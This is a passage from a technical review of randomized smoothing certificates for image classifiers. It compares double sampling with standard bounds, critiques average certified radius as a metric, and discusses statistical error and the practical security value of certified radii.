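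Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments three times with the original code. All but three of their 63 CIFAR-10 results for double sampling were within 1.7 percentage points of the published ones, and the largest difference was 4.2 points. The gain over the standard certificate under generalized noise is therefore mostly reproducible.

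### Is generalized noise worth using?

These results hold the noise fixed, which is the right test of a new certificate. But a user can also choose the noise, and the standard bound does not need the generalized kind. Gupta and colleagues ran both certificates under both noises on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. With Gaussian augmentation, the ACRs were:

| Noise | Standard certificate | Double sampling |
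|---|---|---|
| Generalized Gaussian | 0.435 | 0.467 |
| Ordinary Gaussian | 0.503 | 0.496 |

Double sampling adds 0.032 under generalized noise, but switching to that noise lowers the standard certificate's result by 0.068. Ordinary Gaussian noise with the standard bound, the oldest combination, does best. It leads double sampling with generalized noise by 0.036, mostly because of large radii. At radius 0.25, double sampling with generalized noise certifies slightly more images (52.8% against 51.2%), but at 1.5 it certifies about half as many (4.7% against 8.8%).

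In theory, double sampling is never worse than the standard bound for the same noise, because it uses all the same information plus a second measurement. The small loss under ordinary Gaussian noise must therefore come from sampling. If the second measurement adds nothing, halving both the number of copies drawn from P and the allowed error lowers the maximum certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.61σ. At σ = 0.5, this reduces the radius by 0.10 for an image on which all copies agree.

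The result is the same for two stronger training methods. Consistency training, from *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), adds a term that rewards the network for giving the same prediction on different noisy copies of an image. SmoothMix is designed to make the smoothed classifier's confidence more reliable.

| Training method | Generalized, standard | Generalized, double | Ordinary, standard | Ordinary, double |
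|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.608 | 0.610 | 0.681 | 0.658 |
| SmoothMix | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.691 |

With consistency training and generalized noise, double sampling recovers almost none of the loss. It certifies up to 2.9 percentage points more images at the listed radii, but the ACR barely changes, so it probably loses much of that gain at radii above 1.5. Under ordinary noise, this network still certifies 25% of images at radius 1.5. Many of these images probably have radii near the ceiling, which could explain much of the fall from 0.681 to 0.658.

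Gupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with networks that had first gone through one of two kinds of adversarial training. In all nine combinations of network and training method, including those from the original comparison, ordinary noise with the standard bound has the highest ACR. It leads double sampling with generalized noise by 0.036 to 0.075.

The gap between the two methods depends on the noise level, however. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, with Gaussian augmentation, ordinary noise with the standard bound certifies 24.2% of images, while generalized noise with double sampling certifies 17.5%. At σ = 1.0 the two are close, with 38.4% against 40.1% at radius 0.25, 20.8% against 20.6% at radius 1.0, and 7.2% against 6.2% at radius 2.0.

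Li and colleagues similarly report in their own paper that ordinary Gaussian noise, with strong training and the standard certificate, gives certified accuracy similar to or slightly higher than that of generalized noise with double sampling. Their statement that double sampling "certifies larger robust radii than existing baselines" therefore applies only to comparisons under generalized noise.

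In older work on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 with ordinary noise. Double sampling with generalized noise and similar training certified 48.4%, a difference well within sampling error. Salman and colleagues reached 56% at the same radius with adversarial training, compared with 52.4% for double sampling with its best training method.

Neither paper reports MNIST results for ordinary Gaussian noise, so it is unclear whether the 8.6-point gain is a net improvement or only offsets the loss from using generalized noise. The CIFAR-10 results suggest the second explanation, but MNIST networks tolerate noise much better, so the loss could be smaller there.

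The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between gradient information and double sampling. Li and colleagues point out that the gradient brings only small ℓ2 gains even with 1.25 million copies, while double sampling visibly improves on the standard certificate with 100,000. But the gradient's gain is over the standard certificate for ordinary Gaussian noise, while double sampling's larger gain is over the lower standard certificate that a different noise gives.

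Better training might increase double sampling's advantage over the standard certificate. When Li and colleagues took an ImageNet network trained with ordinary noise and smoothed it with generalized noise, double sampling roughly doubled the certified radius. Training with generalized noise raised the certified accuracy of both certificates but shrank the gap between them, apparently because the network lost some of the concentration property. All existing training methods are designed for the standard certificate, so a method that preserves concentration could favor double sampling. A different noise family, such as the one in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024), might also help.

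### How far could extra measurements go?

In principle, extra measurements can close the whole gap between the certified and the true radius. Li and colleagues prove that one additional distribution is enough for a two-class problem if it covers exactly the region where the base classifier gives one of the labels. The two measurements then determine that region completely. However, choosing such a distribution requires already knowing the region.

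Derivatives also lead to the same limit. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, under Gaussian noise, the derivatives of the top label's probability at a single point determine that probability everywhere. Knowing all of them at x would therefore reveal every perturbation that lowers the top label's probability below one half. But the gradient alone takes a lot of computation, and there are infinitely many higher derivatives.

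Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the known limits of randomized smoothing in high dimension come from how researchers compute certificates, not from smoothing itself. They analyze certificates that combine many noise distributions. They use the extra distributions only for certification, so these do not reduce the smoothed classifier's accuracy.

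Their clearest example uses uniform noise inside a ball and a base classifier whose other label fills a cone with its tip at the input. As the cone narrows to a line, the top label's true probability approaches 1 everywhere, but a certificate based on one noise distribution must treat every point outside the ball as having the other label. In 3,072 dimensions, shifting the ball by 4% of its radius leaves only 27% of its volume inside the original ball, so the certificate fails even though the problem is trivial. This gap is partly specific to uniform noise. Gaussian noise can reach every point, so if p_A were exactly 1, the standard Gaussian radius would be infinite.

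Ettedgui and colleagues also looked for such gaps in real networks. They prove that, under uniform noise, a certificate based on one distribution can be the best possible only where the top label's probability falls as the ball grows. For three CIFAR-10 networks, they increased the ball's radius by 0.05 and found that the probability rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This suggests that many certificates could improve, but it doesn't show by how much. If the two probabilities hardly differ, sampling error alone would make the second estimate higher about half the time, so the result is hard to interpret without the error of each estimate.

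Their general theorem states that a finite number of noise distributions can approximate the true certificate as closely as desired. The proof divides the space around the input into small cubes and measures the classifier's answers in each. Two cubes along each of the 3,072 coordinates would already make about 10⁹²⁵ cubes. Partial knowledge of the decision boundary's shape can reduce the number drastically, but the user would have to prove that this knowledge is correct for the certificate to be valid.

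The runner-up class's probability may be the most useful extra measurement so far, and it takes the least extra computation because it comes from the same votes and needs no second noise distribution. It accounts for the 22% gain in average radius that Voráček found under ordinary Gaussian noise. None of the CIFAR-10 comparisons of double sampling shows a gain in average radius that large, even under the noise that favors double sampling. Delattre and colleagues note that the runner-up's probability helps most at high noise levels, where the votes spread over more classes. When only two labels receive votes for an image, the two formulas agree and there is no gain.

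## Which summary of a test set ranks methods fairly?

Voráček's 22% gain from using the runner-up's probability is measured in ACR, as are many published gains. Sun and colleagues argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric* that ACR has biased the whole field. They surveyed papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that customized the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR and did not have higher certified accuracy at every radius.

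### Why ACR rewards images that are already easy

The standard radius is R = σz, where z = Φ⁻¹(p_A). A small increase in z raises p_A by φ(z) times that increase, where φ is the standard normal density. Turning this around gives the growth of the radius per unit of p_A:

dR/dp_A = σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A)).

The density φ, the height of the bell curve, is nearly zero far from the center, so the radius rises steeply as p_A approaches 1. The table shows this for σ = 1.

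| p_A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0 | 1.28 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| Slope | 2.5 | 5.7 | 38 | 297 | 2,500 |

The slope of the certified radius with respect to p_A is about 1,400 times as large at the highest p_A that N = 100,000 samples can certify as it is at one half. Below one half, the slope is zero because the procedure abstains. Sun and colleagues point out that raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76.

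The slope also acts as a weight in ACR. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes ACR as the integral of the radius over the distribution of p_A. Integrating by parts gives

ACR = ∫ S(p) × (dR/dp) dp,

where p runs from 0.5 to 1 and S(p) is the share of test images whose correct label has a probability of at least p. With N = 100,000, 39% of the total weight falls on values of p above 0.99.

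The slope alone does not prove that ACR is a bad score. An attacker's budget is a distance, not a probability, and ACR counts every unit of distance equally. Sun and colleagues also concede that raising p_A may not be easier on easy images than on hard ones. The remaining objection is about what users value. ACR gives the same credit for extending an image's certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0 as for certifying a radius of 0.7 on an image that had no certificate. Sun and colleagues' example is a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns some of the faces.

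### A classifier that always gives the same answer

They illustrate this with two classifiers on a test set of two equal-sized classes, with σ = 1 and α = 0.001. The constant classifier returns the same label for every input, so it is right on only half the images, with p_A = 1. The other classifier is right on every image, with p_A = 0.9. The table gives both classifiers' ACRs, including a last row calculated for this report with the same formulas.

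| N | Constant classifier | p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.906 | 1.265 |

The ranking changes twice as N grows. The constant classifier's ACR is half the ceiling, which rises without limit. The other classifier's ACR rises quickly at first, as its confidence interval narrows, but cannot exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For all N above 200, the constant classifier has the higher ACR.

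Certified accuracy describes the two classifiers much better. At N = 100,000, the constant classifier certifies 50% of images at every radius up to 3.81, while the other certifies 100% at every radius up to 1.26 and none beyond that.

Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR if N is large enough. Raising σ increases its ACR much faster, because noise never changes its prediction. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test set, a constant classifier with σ = 2.3 and N = 100,000 has an ACR of 0.88, which is higher than the best ACR in their CIFAR-10 comparison, 0.844.

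### Training that discards hard images

To test whether the bias affects real training methods, Sun and colleagues designed a training recipe that neglects hard images. It starts with ordinary Gaussian augmentation. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set, it permanently drops every image for which the network predicts the correct label on less than 40% or 50% of 100 noisy copies, depending on σ. This leaves 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.0. From then on, the recipe shows images with larger radii more often. Because random noise rarely makes the network fail on easy images, the recipe also searches for noise of the same length that does.

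The recipe had the highest ACR of the seven methods at all three noise levels. The table compares the recipe's certified accuracy, in percent, with that of Gaussian augmentation and CAT-RS, a 2023 method that previously had the highest ACR.

| Noise and training | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 | 0 |
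| σ = 0.5, CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5, discarding | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 0 |
| Best σ, Gaussian | – | 81.3 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Best σ, CAT-RS | – | 76.3 | 68.1 | 58.8 | 38.5 | 27.1 | 19.3 |
| Best σ, discarding | – | 76.6 | 69.1 | 59.3 | 38.9 | 29.0 | 20.6 |

At σ = 0.5, the recipe's ACR is 35% higher than that of Gaussian augmentation, but its clean accuracy is 9.4 points lower. All five older methods that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 make the same trade, with lower clean accuracy than Gaussian augmentation at every noise level. On ImageNet, CAT-RS at σ = 1.0 is an exception because it matches Gaussian augmentation on clean images and beats it at every listed radius above zero.

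The case is somewhat weaker because the recipe's lead over CAT-RS is large only at σ = 1.0 (an ACR of 0.844 against 0.815). At σ = 0.25, its ACR averaged 0.561 over three training runs, slightly below the 0.562 of CAT-RS.

Discarding images is also not the main cause of the lost accuracy at the two lower noise levels. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone left clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 81.2% against 81.3%, while the adversarial noise alone lowered it to 76.7%. At σ = 1.0, where the recipe drops 42% of the training images, discarding alone lowered clean accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

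Sun and colleagues' recipe also does well on the best-σ curve, which they recommend in place of ACR. The recipe beats all six other methods at every listed radius from 0.25 onward. The curve takes its small-radius values from σ = 0.25, so it doesn't show the accuracy lost at small radii with larger σ. For a user who knows which radius to defend, the recipe is a good training method. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii.

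### How much of the critique applies to certificates?

Applying a new certificate to a finished classifier changes only the radii, not the predicted labels or the values of p_A, so it cannot make the classifier do worse on hard images. If no radius shrinks, the new certificate is at least as good by both ACR and certified accuracy at every radius.

Relative ACR still depends on N. Double sampling, for instance, has a lower ceiling than the standard bound, so its relative ACR depends on how many images are near that ceiling.

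A mean also doesn't show how the gain is spread across images. A mean gain of 0.05 could come from 0.05 on every image or from 0.5 on one image in ten. For a user who needs a certified radius of 0.5, the uniform gain newly certifies only the images with old radii between 0.45 and 0.5. The concentrated gain could certify up to another 10% of the test set, or no new images if all those that gained already had radii above 0.5.

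In *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023), Cullen, Montague and colleagues therefore compare certificates image by image. They compute three certificates from the same votes and keep the largest. One is the simple formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and the other two, based on Rényi divergence and differential privacy, also use the runner-up's probability. The table shows the gain over the simple formula. The medians and means exclude images for which the simple formula certifies nothing.

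| Dataset and σ | Images with a gain | Median gain | Mean gain | Mean relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 26.1% | 0 | 0.0079 | 52.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 70.2% | 0.079 | 0.12 | 307.1% |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 36.5% | 0 | 0.031 | 181.3% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 60.2% | 0.053 | 0.12 | 99.2% |

An average would hide the information in the first two columns of results, including the fact that almost two thirds of ImageNet images gain nothing at σ = 0.5.

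A paired comparison can still use a weak baseline. Cohen and colleagues proved that no certificate based only on bounds for p_A and p_B can exceed their two-probability formula. All three certificates use only those bounds, so the formula would match or exceed all three on every image, provided p_B is never set above 1 − p_A. Cullen and colleagues mention this tighter formula but use the simple one because Cohen and colleagues used it in their experiments.

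They also report a statistical test with p-values below 0.00001. The new radius is the largest of three radii, one of which is the old radius, so it can never be smaller than the old one. A test of whether radii tend to increase would therefore be significant with about 20 improved images, however small the improvements.

### Curves and distributions

ACR is the area under the certified accuracy curve, so the curve contains everything in ACR and also shows the radii at which two methods differ. However, curves often cross, and then they give no overall ranking. Like ACR, the curve depends on σ, N and α.

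Taking the best σ at each radius removes the dependence on σ but can obscure which classifier each number describes. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists σ = 0.5 as the best noise level for ImageNet at radius 2.0, with 19% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy. But σ = 0.5 cannot certify any radius above 1.91 with N = 100,000. Their detailed results show that the 19% comes from σ = 1.0, where clean accuracy is 44%.

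One alternative is to choose a single σ for each method, so that each curve describes a system someone could use. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) picks the σ with the largest area under the certified accuracy curve. For a classifier, though, that area is the average certified radius (ACR), so choosing σ this way also favors large radii on easy images.

Averages over only the certified or correct images are worse than ACR. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with increasing noise:

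| σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean radius, all images | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Mean radius, correct images only | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| Accuracy on the weakest class | 55.4% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 1.2% |
| Accuracy on the strongest class | 89.2% | 81.9% | 72.8% | 41.0% |

The mean over correctly classified images keeps rising with σ because hard images drop out of it. The mean over all images avoids this error, but it is almost the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 even though accuracy on the weakest class halves. Accuracy by class is therefore worth reporting as well.

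For comparisons across budgets, Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with a large N. A reader can then work out the certified accuracy for any other N and α without running the network. For example, certifying radius 0.5 with σ = 1.0, N = 100 and α = 0.01 requires about 81 votes for the top label. Under their recipe, 31.6% of images have p_A of at least 0.81, so about that share should pass, compared with 36.5% at N = 100,000. This is approximate because images with p_A near 0.81 can fall on either side of the 81-vote threshold by chance.

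Conversely, if a classifier with σ = 0.5 certifies 38.9% of images at radius 1.0, then about 38.9% of images have p_A of at least Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. For a fixed σ, the distribution of p_A and the certified accuracy curve therefore show the same data on different axes. The distribution removes the dependence on N and α, but not on σ, since a p_A of 0.98 means a radius of 0.51 at σ = 0.25 and 2.05 at σ = 1.0.

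Sun and colleagues call one classifier better than another only if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, at least as many of its images reach p. This rule ranks classifiers under the standard bound at any budget, but it leaves many pairs unranked. For example, Gaussian augmentation is best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at every noise level and worse than the newer methods at high p.

### Why the distribution of p_A cannot rank certificates

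Two certificates applied to the same classifier under the same noise have the same distribution of p_A, so comparing these distributions shows no gain from a new certificate, even one that doubles every radius. The gain comes from information that the distribution of p_A leaves out, such as the gradient or the votes under a second noise distribution. The distribution of p_A also omits the runner-up's probability, which lets the two-probability formula certify some images with p_A below one half. These images are outside the range from 0.5 to 1 that Sun and colleagues compare.

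p_A also does not determine the shape of the certified region, which can be a ball or an ellipsoid for the same p_A. In dual smoothing, the final radius can depend on the votes for the noise level, which p_A does not include.

For certificates based on two probabilities, Cullen and colleagues extend the idea by plotting each image according to p_A and p_B. One can then mark the regions where each formula gives the larger radius and count the images in each. Drawing these regions requires no dataset. Both probabilities tend to be lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because votes spread over more classes.

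Certificates that use many measurements don't fit on such a map, but researchers can always compare the radii directly. This is best done image by image, since two separate distributions of radii don't show which images gained a larger radius.

### How much can 500 images tell us?

With 500 test images, a certified accuracy near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 percentage points. If researchers tested two methods on separate sets of 500 images, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points, and a lead of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

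Using the same images for both methods usually reduces this error a lot, because images that both certify or both fail to certify cancel out. Suppose that out of n images, the new method certifies b that the old one does not, and fails on c that the old one certifies. The difference in certified accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

With n = 500, b = 20 and c = 5, the lead is still 3.0 points, but its standard error is 1.0 point, so the lead is now three standard errors instead of one.

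Most tables don't give b and c. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, Sun and colleagues report 33.6% for dual smoothing and 30.8% for multi-scale smoothing. All their ImageNet figures are multiples of 0.2%, which suggests that they tested 500 images and that dual smoothing led by 14. The standard error of that lead would be 0.7 percentage points if dual smoothing certified every image that multi-scale smoothing did, and 3.0 points if the two sets of certified images were unrelated. The actual value is probably in between, so readers can't tell whether the lead is more than chance. They could check if each image's label and radius were published.

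Pairing helps with average radii too. If radii have a standard deviation of 0.6 across images, their average over 500 images has a standard error of 0.027. If the gain from a new certificate has a standard deviation of only 0.1, the average gain has a standard error of 0.0045. When both certificates use the same votes, as in the comparison by Cullen and colleagues, much of the sampling noise also cancels.

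None of this covers the randomness of training. When Sun and colleagues trained with their recipe three times, clean accuracy varied by 0.1 to 0.4 points. A comparison of two certificates on one network is fair for that network, but the gain may differ for another.

### Relative gains and choices made after the results

Relative gains in certified accuracy are easy to misread because accuracy is itself a percentage. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, dual smoothing's 15.6% relative lead over multi-scale smoothing is a lead of 6.1 percentage points, or 10.1% fewer uncertified images. Relative gains can also rank results differently from gains in percentage points. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report relative advantages of 8.6% at radius 0.5 and 9.1% at radius 1.5, but the first is larger in percentage points, at 4.8 against 2.8. Just beyond the largest radius the baseline can certify, its certified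 accuracy is zero, so any improvement is an infinite relative gain.

Averaging relative gains over images makes this worse, because images with almost no radius dominate the result. An image whose radius rises from 0.001 to 0.05 gains 4,900%, and one such image in a hundred adds 49 percentage points to the average. This is how a mean gain of 0.031 on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 becomes 181.3%, even though the median radius under the simple formula is 1.18, which makes 0.031 less than 3% of a typical radius. Dividing one average radius by the other is a safer way to express the gain as a percentage.

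Choosing the radius or σ after seeing the results biases the comparison. If three noise levels were equally good and had independent errors of 2.2 points, the highest of the three results would be 1.9 points too high on average. The errors are smaller and more alike when all three use the same images, but the bias still favors the method with more settings to choose from. Reporting only the largest gain over ten radii creates the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by choosing σ on separate images and fixing the radius in advance. ImageNet has enough images for this, since its usual test set has 50,000 and most smoothing papers certify only 500.

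### What does a larger radius buy in practice?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different label. It does not show that the current label is correct or that the input is unaltered, so an attacked image can be certified with the wrong label. They describe a useless classifier that certifies every input because it returns the same label with probability 0.75 everywhere.

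This objection is serious when a running system treats a single radius as a sign of safety, but it is weaker against certified accuracy, which counts only correctly labeled images. If 60% of clean test images have the right label and a radius of at least 0.5, then about 60% of similar images will keep the right label under any attack up to 0.5, even if the system does not detect the attack.

The attacker must also stay within the certified kind of perturbation. A slight rotation of an image can have a large ℓ2 length, and so can a faint change to every pixel. ImageNet networks usually receive 150,528 pixel values, so changing each by one step out of 255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.5. No person would notice it, but a certificate of 0.5 does not cover it. Cullen and colleagues agree that larger certificates lower the risk for this reason. They add that a radius of 2 is hard to interpret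 unless we know how far apart the data are, since many other clean inputs may lie within that distance, or none.

Publishing radii can help an attacker, who learns where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The value of a larger certified radius depends on the attacker's limit on perturbation size. Average certified radius (ACR) rises by the same amount whether one image's radius grows from 1.0 to 1.1 or another's grows from 0.45 to 0.55. If the attacker's limit is 0.5, only the second increase matters, because it protects an image that had no guarantee at that distance.
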